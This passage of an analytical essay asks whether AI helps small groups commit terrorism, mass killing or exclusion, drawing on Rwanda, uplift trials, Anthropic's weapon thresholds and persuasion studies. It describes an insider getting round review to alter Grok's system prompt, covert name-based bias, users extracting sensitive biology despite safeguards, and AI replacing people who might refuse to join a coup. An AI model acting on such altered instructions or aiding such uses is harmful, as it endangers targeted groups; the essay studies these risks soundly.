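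Many specialists have favoured the first. Hadley himself said in July 2025 that terrorists were using AI to speed up what they already did rather than revolutionise it, as ADF Magazine (2026) reports. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Hall thought that gains in attack planning might be "incremental rather than dramatic".

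Terrorists have been quick to adopt new means of communication, from newspapers to live video, because they want an audience. They have been much more conservative about weapons. Al-Qaeda spent years on chemical and biological research without developing a serious capability, and Aum Shinrikyo also fell far short of its aims. In the 2000s, American and British leaders warned of terrorist weapons of mass destruction and then of devastating terrorist cyberattacks, but in the following years attackers in Western cities mostly used knives, guns and vehicles. Cheap, reliable methods appeal to attackers who will probably get only one attempt.

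In *The Pandemonium Narrative and Its Limits*, Broekaert and Clarke criticise the habit of assuming that extremists adopt new technology quickly and skilfully. The Council of Europe found that adoption depends on each group's strategy, structure, resources and contacts, and on pressure from counterterrorism. On this view, Boko Haram is a poor guide to how others adopt AI, because it had outside trainers, money for subscriptions and a war in which to test the tools, all of which a lone man in Lyon lacks.

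Alarm also has drawbacks. A security service that spends its time on AI-designed weapons has less time to prevent knife attacks, and a government that fears an exotic attack may adopt bad policies to prevent it. The fear that terrorists would obtain weapons of mass destruction was part of the British case for invading Iraq in 2003.

Europol's figures for 2025 look much as the sceptics would expect. EU countries reported 45 terrorist attacks, of which 22 were completed, 20 were foiled and three failed. Six people died, compared with five in 2024, when there were 58 attacks. Most attacks and plots involved lone actors or small cells using simple methods. The most common were stabbing (15 cases) and bombing (11). Lone actors carried out 12 of the 22 completed attacks, nine of them with a blade. START InSight (2026), which tracks jihadist attacks in Europe, classes 92% of the 2025 incidents as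 individual and often improvised, whereas organised operations were typical in 2015–2017.

AI has probably not transformed terrorism in Europe yet. If it had, we should expect to see more than this after three years of widely available chatbots. But I don't find the figures reassuring about the future.

Europol suggests that attackers may use simple methods because they lack experience or have no network to give them resources and guidance. A chatbot can provide guidance. Of the 486 people arrested for terrorist offences in 2025, at least 130 were 18 or younger, and few teenagers can have had much training. Europol also warns that modern technology keeps lowering the barriers to sophisticated attacks, even for lone actors and small cells. The simple methods of 2025 may therefore reflect a shortage of expertise that AI could reduce, as well as a preference for cheap and reliable methods.

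*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) separates the knowledge barrier to catastrophic terrorism, which AI appears to be lowering, from the barriers of materials and organisation, which may hold. It also describes a barrier of motive, since groups that depend on local people for recruits and money risk losing both if they kill indiscriminately.

That last restraint is weaker when a group targets a particular population. A movement can massacre people its supporters already despise without losing those supporters, and may even gain some. The Islamic State, for example, did not need the goodwill of the Yazidis. Preventing attacks by such groups therefore depends more on the constraints of materials and organisation.

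### Evidence that would decide between the two readings

If AI only makes terrorism more efficient, there may be more plots and quicker planning, but lone attackers will keep using knives and cars, and their complex plots will fail about as often as before. If AI is changing what small groups can do, lone attackers will start to succeed with methods that used to take an organisation. The number of plots involving a chatbot would rise in either case, so it does little to show which is happening.

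Failure rates would be more informative. Europol already separates completed, failed and foiled attacks, so a researcher could track how often inexperienced people succeed with complex methods, and compare those who used AI with those who did not. Three failed attacks in a year are far too few for this, so the researcher would need to pool records from many countries over several years. The comparison would also have to account for the possibility that AI users are more capable or determined to begin with.

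Case files could show how AI contributed to attacks. Investigators who have an attacker's chatbot conversations can look for where he got stuck, what the chatbot gave him, and whether he had already failed to find it elsewhere. A few well-documented cases in which a plot stalled, moved forward after an AI answer and then succeeded would be stronger evidence than a long list of attackers who had chatbot accounts. Companies hold many of these conversations and courts see some, but researchers rarely see any.

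Only selected Boko Haram commanders received training, so in principle one could compare their attacks before and after it with those of untrained commanders. The factions presumably chose their better commanders, which would make AI look more effective than it was, and reliable records of who led which attack may not exist. Even a rough comparison, though, would provide evidence that interviews cannot about whether AI made attacks more effective.

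Researchers can directly test whether AI lowers the knowledge barrier without waiting for attacks. They can give novices a harmless task that requires skills similar to those needed for an attack, let half use AI and the other half only a search engine, and compare how many in each group complete it. Some researchers have begun to do this for laboratory biology. Such a trial would be weaker evidence of whether a frightened or angry person, working in secret and unable to ask a colleague for help, could do the same.

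## Could AI let a few people carry out mass killing on their own?

Killing on the scale of a genocide has so far required many participants. In Rwanda in 1994, soldiers, militiamen and civilians killed at least 500,000 people, mostly from the Tutsi minority, in about 100 days. Rogall, an economist who studied how civilians without military training became killers there, argues that the death toll could only be so high because so many of them joined in. A small group using AI to kill on that scale would need a substitute for all these participants.

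### How many people took part in Rwanda

Estimates of the number of perpetrators in the Rwandan genocide once ranged from tens of thousands to three million, and the highest figure would have meant every Hutu adult in the country. Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, replaced these guesses with a calculation. He counted as a perpetrator anyone who joined an attack meant to kill or seriously injure a civilian. He interviewed 210 prisoners who had confessed and been sentenced, and asked how many people had been in their group and how many places they came from.

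On average, a group contained 22 people from each cellule, the smallest administrative unit in Rwanda. Genocide took place in about 5,850 cellules, which gives nearly 129,000 people. Straus added soldiers and militiamen, allowed for groups whose members changed from day to day, and lowered the total for areas with few attacks. His final estimate was 175,000 to 210,000 perpetrators, or 14% to 17% of adult Hutu men.

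Nyseth Nzitatira, Edgerton and Frizzell used court records instead in *Analyzing Participation in the 1994 Genocide in Rwanda* (2023). They matched the files of about 1.6 million trials in the gacaca courts, which the Rwandan government set up to try genocide suspects. They estimate that the courts found about 230,000 people guilty of violence and more than 600,000 others guilty only of property crimes. The court records have flaws, and other researchers have estimated 423,000 or even 510,000 violent participants. But two very different methods both give roughly 200,000, so that is a reasonable working figure.

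Some of these people killed far more than others. Straus's interviewees admitted to an average of 0.7 killings each. If 180,000 ordinary participants killed at that rate, they would account for only a quarter of 500,000 deaths. The other 20,000, mainly soldiers, militiamen and unusually zealous civilians, would have killed about 19 people each. Straus doubts the exact numbers, and prisoners have reasons to understate what they did, but he thinks the general pattern is probably right. Human Rights Watch likewise describes soldiers who may each have killed dozens or hundreds by firing into crowds, and groups of men with clubs who together killed one person.

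So a much smaller force of 20,000 might have done most of the killing, but that is still the size of a small army. Besides killing, the other participants worked in groups to stop people at roadblocks and search houses, fields and marshes for anyone in hiding. Only one of Straus's interviewees said he had attacked alone.

In Rwanda in 1994, 200,000 perpetrators killed 500,000 people, an average of 2.5 deaths per perpetrator. For ten people to kill as many, each would have to kill 50,000, or 20,000 times the Rwandan average. They could not do that with the weapons used in 1994, however efficiently they used them, so they would need a different kind of weapon or a very large non-human workforce.

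### Replacing people who might refuse

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group might use advanced AI to seize a country, including by replacing the people a coup depends on. Someone who wants to take power illegally has always needed others, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the government running. Any of them can refuse, desert or warn others. If AI systems could do this work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer have to persuade anyone to help.

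Mass killing depends on the work of many people. Clerks compile lists of victims, specialists make or repair weapons, drivers bring supplies, and others guard prisoners and kill them. A plan can fail because too few people will do one of these jobs. Software that did the job without refusing would remove this obstacle, along with the risk that a person doing that job would tell their family or a journalist about the plan.

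The Rwandan genocide suggests that people's refusal to kill can be a weak protection. Straus estimates that more than four in five Hutu men did not join the attacks, and the genocide did not reach Giti, a district under government control. But the organisers controlled most of the state and found enough willing or frightened people elsewhere. Attackers also killed some Hutu who refused to take part. AI would have made less difference to organisers like these than to a leader whose followers would not take part in mass killing, or to someone with no followers.

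The argument also depends on AI obeying orders. Most commercial models refuse at least some dangerous requests. A militia can threaten a conscript's family but has no such hold over a model, so a well-designed model might be harder to coerce. This offers little protection if the person giving the orders can remove the safeguards, as an insider at an AI company or the user of an open-weight model might. The argument is therefore most worrying when applied to people who control the AI system.

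AI can also replace some of these workers more easily than others. Compiling lists is office work, and current models can already do much of it. They can do part of a specialist's work, such as explaining or planning, but they cannot do physical work such as carrying boxes or standing at a roadblock.

### Labour, supplies and secrecy

An AI agent could have kept records of the Islamic State's Yazidi captives, but people would still have had to lock the doors, bring food and chase anyone who ran away. Robots may eventually do such work. Until they can do it cheaply and in large numbers, a plan that depends on physically controlling a population will need many people.

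A small group would therefore look for a method that needs less labour, and such methods usually need unusual supplies. Even Aum Shinrikyo fell far short of its aims with methods of this kind. An AI system can describe equipment but cannot make anyone sell it, and some sellers check their customers, including many companies that make DNA to order. The group also needs premises and time to learn from its mistakes. AI advice may reduce the number of mistakes, but the group must still obtain materials and get its experiments to work.

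AI could make secrecy easier or harder. It reduces the number of accomplices who might talk, but a company's chatbot leaves a record of the user's questions. Someone who avoids this by using an open-weight model would still leave traces through purchases, deliveries and failed experiments. More ambitious plans tend to leave more traces. A knife attack can be prepared in an afternoon, but an attempt to kill thousands would probably take months, giving other people more time to notice something.

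### A plan with five steps

The value of AI to a small group depends heavily on how many of these difficulties it eases. Suppose a plan has five independent steps, all of which must succeed, and the attacker has a 30% chance at each. His chance of completing the plan is 0.3 to the fifth power, or about 0.2%. The figures in the table are invented and don't describe any particular weapon.

| What AI changes | Chance of success | Increase |
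|---|---|---|
| Nothing: every step stays at 30% | 0.24% | None |
| One step rises to 60% | 0.49% | 2 times |
| One step becomes certain | 0.81% | 3.3 times |
| Four steps rise to 60% | 3.9% | 16 times |
| All five steps rise to 60% | 7.8% | 32 times |

If AI doubles the chance of success at one step, the overall chance only doubles, and even perfect help with that step would leave it below 1%. But the gains multiply across steps, so doubling the chance at all five would make overall success 32 times as likely.

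Much of the disagreement about AI and mass killing comes from people believing different rows of the table. Someone who thinks AI mainly provides knowledge will expect a small effect, since knowledge is only one of the things an attacker lacks. Someone who thinks AI agents will plan, find suppliers, correct mistakes and keep the operation hidden will expect a very large one, even if the two agree completely about how well a model answers biology questions.

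The arithmetic is incomplete. An attacker may get to repeat a failed step, which would make his chances better than the table shows. Wrong advice could make a step less likely to succeed. The steps may also depend on each other, since a person who can do one difficult task is often good at the next. These complications change the numbers, but help with one step still differs from help with all of them. Researchers have to measure each step separately to find out which of the two is closer to what AI provides.

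### Trials of biological uplift

In 2025, Righetti knew of no public experiment on novices' laboratory work, but has since helped to run one. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks, which together served as a safe model of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

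The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The other 76 could use only the internet. Nobody taught either group the laboratory methods. The LLM group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the automatic filters that normally block dangerous requests.

The trial's main outcome was whether a participant completed the three central tasks. Four people in the LLM group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Chance could easily explain this difference, so AI gave no detectable uplift on this measure.

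The other results are more favourable to AI. Its users had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. AI seemed to help most with growing cells, where 69% succeeded with it and 55% without, and its users typically finished about six days sooner. The researchers divided the work into 22 stages, and the AI users were ahead at 21 of them. People with AI seem to have found it easier to get started, though few finished.

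Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks. They estimated that AI would make success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have made novices anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than twice as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after the main result proved uninformative, so it deserves less weight than a test planned from the start.

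If gains of this size multiplied, as in the table, three independent improvements of 1.4 times would make success at all three central tasks nearly three times as likely. The same statistical model estimated that it was only 1.3 times as likely, though this estimate also had a wide range. This is weak evidence against the idea that a modest benefit at each step becomes a large one overall.

The trial did not find an effect from AI, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. Its designers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the LLM group to complete the central tasks. The actual rates were far lower, and at those rates a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of completion only about 36% of the time.

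The participants' behaviour helps explain the disappointing results. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which makes sense for work that depends on seeing how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like. The models also made frequent mistakes in the task that needed the most design work, and novices would struggle to notice them. Over the eight weeks, the AI users became less confident in AI, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

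Hong and colleagues also left out some of the obstacles a real attacker would face. They provided a working laboratory and a stock of materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one complete project. The trial therefore did not test whether AI helps someone obtain supplies or stay hidden. Participants were mostly students working openly in the daytime, and they could not study the tasks at home. A determined attacker might put in more hours but would not be given a laboratory.

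AI has produced much larger gains in work done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without LLMs on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity. The novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those without. Experts using only the internet had worked on four of the sets, and the novices with LLMs did better than the experts on three of those. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

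The ratios of four and 1.4 are not directly comparable, because the first is based on accuracy on a problem and the second on success in a laboratory. But we would expect a gap like this if AI helps a great deal with knowledge and design and much less with manual work. That would place current systems nearer the top of the table than the bottom.

Zhang also found that the models often did better alone than with a novice using them, which means the novices weren't getting the best out of them. If an AI agent could do the computer work itself, the user's lack of skill would matter less. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity (2026)*, a review of the field, notes that models can do more when software lets them plan and use other tools. The review suggests that people with basic university training in biology may benefit more than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the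 answers. Trials that recruit only beginners could therefore miss the people to whom AI gives the most dangerous help.

Hong and colleagues tested models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best systems. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models from 2026. The AI company Reflection describes a small planning exercise in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Novices wrote a plan using either Reflection's model Beam or a rival model, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift. That conclusion is too strong, because the company says the results were not statistically significant, and comparing two models cannot show what either adds to a web search. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

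### What Anthropic says about its own models

Companies also test their models before release and describe the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic, which makes Claude, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological (CB) weapons. CB-1 concerns known weapons and covers models that could significantly help people with only a basic technical background. CB-2 concerns new weapons, whose development would normally take rare expertise.

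Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic found only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, an earlier model that it had also judged to be below CB-2. Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses behind that judgement, which limit its ability to substitute for scarce experts. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* also lists the less powerful Claude Sonnet 5.5 as a model the company treats as CB-1.

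CB-1 is the more relevant threshold for an attack by a few people, since they are more likely to copy a known weapon than invent one. Anthropic's judgement seems at odds with the laboratory trial, where AI gave novices little or no measurable help. This may be partly because the models have changed. The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users* reports that Anthropic's older models could not give real help with dangerous biological research when the company tested them last year, whereas newer ones can handle much more complex scientific work. Anthropic may also be applying safeguards as a precaution, before it has proof of uplift.

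The newspaper also describes a scientist who used Claude for a grant application in May 2026. The proposed research could have made a virus more dangerous, and Anthropic found signs that it was for a military research body. Anthropic stopped this and several similar attempts, though it could not always tell weapons work from medical research. The scientist was trained and apparently not acting independently. The case fits the view that trained people can get more from these systems than beginners can.

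Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covers a change to CB-2, the company's threshold for new weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, CB-2 used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" an attacker and now applies to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may already significantly help relevant attackers but do not meet the new threshold, so a model's being below CB-2 does not mean that it gives skilled attackers little help.

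The new wording is close to the question of whether AI can replace the people a plan needs. A threshold based on replacement could miss cases where AI greatly helps an attacker without replacing anyone. For example, if AI doubled a skilled team's chance of success at each of five steps, the team would be 32 times as likely to succeed overall with the same members.

Anthropic is also judging its own product, and it earns more if it can release the product widely. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 does describe some restrictions. The two are versions of the same model, and the one for general use has extra safeguards against certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Even so, independent laboratory trials would be better evidence of what these models add than a company's classification of them.

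### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon could replace the person who pulls the trigger, because it selects and attacks its targets without a further human decision. Torres' *Omniviolence Is Coming and the World Isn't Ready* (Nautilus, 2019) discusses what this might mean. "Omniviolence" is the political scientist Daniel Deudney's term for a world in which almost anyone can attack anyone else on a large scale. In such a world, fewer and fewer killers would be needed for a given number of deaths. The computer scientist Stuart Russell similarly says that millions of guns matter little without a million soldiers to use them.

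Torres describes a scenario but gives no evidence that the ratio has fallen this far, and admits that defences might advance faster than weapons. Armed groups had done far less by 2021. Kreps cites a study that found 440 cases of non-state actors using weaponised drones, nearly all of them in the Middle East and North Africa. In one of them, in 2017, the Islamic State dropped an explosive on a residential complex in Iraq and injured three people. The drones were at most partly autonomous, and operators still had to prepare and launch them. The war in Ukraine has since made drones with some autonomy far more common, so private groups are now closer to getting the technology than those figures suggest.

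Using an automated weapon can still take a lot of human work. Kreps describes the killing of an Iranian nuclear scientist, apparently by Israel, with a gun that used AI to help identify and aim at him. To kill this one person, agents had to smuggle the equipment into Iran and assemble it, and a person still fired the gun remotely. Mass-produced weapons would need less work for each death, but a private group would still have to acquire, store, transport and maintain them without attracting attention.

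Another difficulty is telling victims apart from other people. Kreps points out that software may mistake a civilian for a fighter, and that a situation can be too complicated for any program to anticipate. An attacker's own people may be just as hard to tell from his victims. In Rwanda, Hutu and Tutsi spoke the same language and often married each other, and the killers relied partly on neighbours who knew which families were Tutsi.

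Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. A group of government experts has been working on the elements of a possible agreement and must report to the convention's review conference in 2026. The talks proceed by consensus, so a few military powers can block a binding result. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution that opened further consultations in New York. Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on any whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, with strict limits on all others.

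Kreps doubts that a ban would work, because she thinks AI is too widespread to control and an agreement between states would not bind the private actors who worry her. She prefers practical measures, such as software that drone manufacturers install to limit where their products can fly. She also reports the military objection that a country that gives up these weapons will be at a disadvantage if Russia and China deploy them.

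Her point about private actors is only partly right. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds states, but it requires them to write its prohibitions into their criminal law, so private individuals can go to prison for breaking them. A treaty on autonomous weapons could do the same and restrict what companies may make and sell. It would have much less effect on someone who adapts ordinary commercial equipment, and manufacturers' own limits might help more there.

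### Weapons said to select victims by ancestry

A weapon that harmed only people of one ancestry would spare an attacker from having to protect his own side. The British Medical Association warned in 1999 that advances in genetics might make such weapons possible, and repeated the warning in 2004. The ICRC expressed a similar fear in 2002 and thought the possibility was probably not far off. Neither organisation reported that anyone had made such a weapon.

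Human genetics gives reason to doubt that a genetically targeted weapon could harm only its intended victims. The American Society of Human Genetics stated in 2018 that humans do not fall into biologically distinct subcategories. Most genetic variation changes gradually from one population to another, and populations overlap considerably. The society was answering claims of racial supremacy and did not assess weapons, but its point is relevant because persecuted groups are often social or political categories. Straus, for example, thinks the Tutsi were probably not a bounded group with a shared biology.

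Biological weapons are illegal whether or not they can single out an ethnic group. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing and stockpiling them, whoever the intended target is, and obliges its members to prevent such work on their territory. In 2004 the UN Security Council also required all states to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to obtain them. Someone who released a biological weapon in order to destroy an ethnic group could also be guilty of genocide, even if most of the people who fell ill belonged to other groups, which could easily happen if the attacker wrongly believed the weapon was selective.

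## How could a private actor use AI to exclude a group without killing anyone?

Pushing a group out of public life takes much less power than killing its members. It requires no weapon and little secrecy, and some ways of doing it are legal. A private actor might use AI to turn the public against a group, to wear its members down with complaints and threats, or to tamper with a system that millions of people rely on.

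A campaign to incite hatred can make people lose their jobs and leave them unsafe in the street, even if it never leads to violence. The person behind it may hope that killing will follow, but he does not need to do any of it himself.

### Hate radio in Rwanda

Some of the best evidence on whether propaganda makes people attack a group comes from Radio Télévision Libre des Mille Collines (RTLM), a Rwandan station that began broadcasting in July 1993. It mixed popular music and call-in shows with abuse of the Tutsi, whom its presenters called cockroaches. During the genocide, the presenters urged listeners to kill and sometimes told them where to find particular people.

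*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) used Rwanda's hills to estimate the effect of the radio station that called for genocide. Hills can block a radio signal, and whether one stands between a village and the transmitter should have little to do with how the villagers feel about Tutsi. The study compared the share of each village that had reception with the number of people prosecuted there for violence. A typical difference in coverage between villages, about 23 percentage points, was associated with 12% to 13% more participation in the violence. Reception of another station, which did not call for genocide, made no difference.

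Overall, he attributed about 10% of participation to RTLM, or 51,000 of the roughly 509,000 people prosecuted. (Other methods give about 200,000 perpetrators, so the percentage is more useful than the headcount.) Much of the effect was indirect. Of the 22,000 extra militia participants, 6,000 joined because of reception in their own village, and the other 16,000 joined because neighbouring villages could hear the station. Broadcasts may have persuaded a few local leaders, who then recruited others face to face.

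Straus had earlier questioned the popular belief that radio drove the genocide in *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*. Fewer than 10% of Rwandans owned a radio, although many listened together, and killing began early in some areas that the signal probably did not reach. The UN tribunal listed about ten cases in which an attack followed a broadcast naming a person or place. Even 200 such cases would be a small share of the total. Straus concluded that the station had a "marginal but real impact". An estimate that the station caused 10% of participation seems compatible with that conclusion.

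In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?*, Danning (2018) objects that reception is a poor measure of listening. Rwandans often gathered where the signal was good, so most of a village might hear a station that reached a fifth of its land. He also found that Yanagizawa-Drott's statistical model predicted violence about as well when he removed reception from it.

Both points weaken the estimate, but neither shows that RTLM had no effect. Random errors in measuring who listened would usually make a real effect look smaller, though errors that vary with the terrain could make it look smaller or larger. A cause responsible for a tenth of participation may also add very little to a prediction when villages differ in so many other ways. The station probably added to the violence, but nobody can say with much confidence by how much.

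RTLM is also an imperfect example of a private actor. Its founders had close ties to the ruling elite, and after extremists took over the government in April 1994, it became in effect the new government's broadcaster. Part of its message was that killers would go unpunished, which a propagandist without state backing cannot credibly promise.

### Facebook in Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army drove hundreds of thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, into Bangladesh. A year later, a United Nations fact-finding mission reported that extremist Buddhist groups such as MaBaTha had led a long campaign of dehumanising language against them. The authorities condoned the campaign and repeated its themes in milder terms. Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018), a legal commentary on the findings, attributes the hate speech to both non-state actors and the military.

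For most users in Myanmar, Facebook was the internet, which made it a useful tool for spreading hatred. The mission called the company's response slow and ineffective. It did not establish how much violence the posts had caused, and it called for an independent study of that question. It also regretted that Facebook could not provide data for the country.

Myanmar is a well-documented case of private groups such as MaBaTha spreading hatred through a commercial platform, but nobody has measured the effect of their posts. The army led the expulsion of the Rohingya and organised the local civilians who took part, so MaBaTha could not have achieved it by posting alone.

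### What AI persuasion adds

RTLM broadcast one message to everyone, whereas a chatbot can argue with thousands of people at once and answer each person's objections. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI does this compared with skilled people, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 participants across four experiments.

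In the three experiments on attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with either an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political. The human persuaders included ordinary people, professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win up to £1,000.

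AI moved people about 13 points towards the proposal compared with the control group. The debaters moved them 8.3 points, the canvassers 6.9 and ordinary people 4.7. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had outperformed them did not significantly improve their results.

AI seems to have won by supplying more material. It made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were also bad at noticing false claims, and inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. A propagandist could exploit this by having an AI fill conversations with invented crimes and statistics about a minority.

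But the effect had mostly faded when the researchers went back to the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. A hate campaign would presumably rely on repeated conversations, and nobody knows yet whether those would sustain or increase the effect.

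The experiments also fall well short of showing that AI could persuade people to shut out a neighbour. In the fourth, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, against 7 pence for professional canvassers, so AI can change behaviour as well as opinions. But giving a few pence to a children's charity is easy, and the effect was undetectable about four and a half months later. The participants were also paid to take part, and the attitude conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, whereas a propagandist first has to get a stranger's attention.

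Judging by Rwanda, a private actor might do better to concentrate on a few people who can organise others. The persuasion experiments are least informative about this approach because the persuaders and participants were strangers. A militia leader's friends may influence him far more than any chatbot.

### Complaints, threats and exposure

A private actor doesn't need to persuade the members of a group if it can frighten or exhaust them into withdrawing. In 2020 two American political activists, Jacob Wohl and Jack Burkman, used a commercial calling service, without AI, to make about 85,000 automated telephone calls to voters. The recorded message falsely warned that voting by post would put people in a database that police could use to pursue old warrants and creditors to collect debts. The two men had discussed by email which Black neighbourhoods to call. In 2023 a federal judge in New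 York held them liable for voter intimidation.

A private actor can also use official procedures to exclude people. Before Georgia's January 2021 runoff election, the Texas group True the Vote announced challenges to the eligibility of more than 360,000 voters. It had found the names by matching the voter roll against change-of-address records, which ordinary software can do. A federal trial judge ruled in 2024 that the list was unreliable but that the group's opponents had not proved intimidation. The group did not select voters by ethnicity or religion, so the case shows how the method works but is not a proven attack on a target group.

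Harassers can also expose people. In January 2022 an Indian app called Bulli Bai displayed photographs of more than 100 Muslim women, including journalists and activists, as though they were for sale, though there was no real auction. Its makers needed only a simple website and pictures copied from social media. Some women had closed their social media accounts after a similar app appeared the year before.

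In 2018 somebody used AI face-swapping software to put the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who is Muslim, into a pornographic video, and her telephone number circulated with it. She wrote afterwards that she had become more cautious and censored herself online. The culprit is unknown, so we cannot tell whether an independent actor was responsible. The target was also one woman who had made political enemies.

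Of these four cases, only the attack on Ayyub used AI. Harassment on this scale was already easy, but AI could make it more varied and selective. An office that can dismiss 10,000 identical complaints together may have to read each one if they differ in wording and detail. AI agents could also search public records to work out who belongs to a group. A small charity or a local official would struggle to answer complaints as fast as software could send them, and a bank might find it cheaper to close an account than to investigate each accusation against its holder.

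These uses are plausible, but none of the four cases shows them in practice. Pauwels (2022), in *Safeguarding Against the Misuse and Abuse of Artificial Intelligence*, warns that digital identity systems and automated financial checks can shut vulnerable communities out of banking. She cites Kenya, where at least five million people reportedly could not get the documents they needed for a new biometric identity scheme. Ethnic, racial and religious minorities were especially affected. The Kenyan government ran the scheme, so the example shows how badly a missing document can harm people, but not that a private actor has exploited such a system.

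### Control of a widely used AI system

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that white people there are being exterminated. It often did so in reply to questions about something else. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics.

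xAI attributed the remarks to an "unauthorized modification" of Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before any user's question. According to the company's statement, which Gizmodo reproduces, somebody made the change at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI normally reviewed such changes, but the person responsible had got round the review, as Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports. The company promised further checks on its employees. It did not name the person, and Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that it did not say what had happened to the staff involved.

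If xAI's account is right, someone inside the company could change what a chatbot told users across a major social network within hours, without colleagues' approval and without retraining the model. The Decoder (2025) reports that xAI had given a similar explanation for an earlier episode in February, so its controls were still too weak three months later.

The episode is much weaker evidence of an attempt to exclude anyone. The account comes from xAI, the motive is unknown, and no group lost rights or services as a result. Grok's words also do not reliably show what the person wanted, because a short instruction can have effects its writer did not foresee. In NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics, explains that language models do not precisely understand their system prompts. He was commenting on Grok's antisemitic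 replies that July. Those replies followed changes xAI had made itself, so outsiders can find it hard to tell sabotage from careless management.

Users noticed the May change to Grok quickly because the replies were absurd. A careful insider might instead make a system give slightly worse advice about benefits or job applications to people with certain names. Each user would see only their own answer, so to find the difference, someone would have to send many pairs of questions that differed only in the name. The Grok episode doesn't suggest that anyone has tried this, but it does show that an insider could have had the access to do it.

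After the incident, xAI published Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders check them for crude changes but would not reveal a bias introduced in training. Internal review protects a company from unauthorised changes by its engineers, but not from its owner, whose order would authorise the same change. Similarly, in their work on persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues say that the companies that build these systems could gain influence by choosing which positions their models will argue for.

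### How exclusion builds up

Suppose ten services, such as a bank, a letting agency and an employer, each wrongly turn away 5% of a group's members. If the refusals are independent, about 40% of the members will be refused at least once, though no single service looks especially hostile. Now suppose all ten buy their screening software from one supplier, and the software rejects the same people every time. Only 5% are refused, but they can't get a home, a job or a bank account from any of the ten. A shared AI system can therefore affect fewer people but exclude them completely, and whoever controls it doesn't need an accomplice at each service.

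Much of the harm also leaves no record. A woman who closes her social media account after a threat seems to have made her own choice, as does a man who decides not to vote. Companies count complaints and refusals but have no reason to count people who never applied.

The UN mission traced the gradual exclusion of the Rohingya back to the 1960s, through decades of official stigma that left them effectively stateless. It found that this lack of legal status made them much more vulnerable and contributed to the extreme violence that followed. The state was mainly responsible. A private actor would find it hard to take away anyone's citizenship, but it could contribute to similar exclusion by making a group's absence from jobs, schools and public debate seem normal.

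### Where bias and opinion end

Unequal treatment by an AI system is often unintended. A recruitment tool that learns from past hiring decisions may copy the prejudices of past managers. Many countries prohibit such results even when they are unintended, so an unlawful system isn't necessarily part of a campaign of exclusion.

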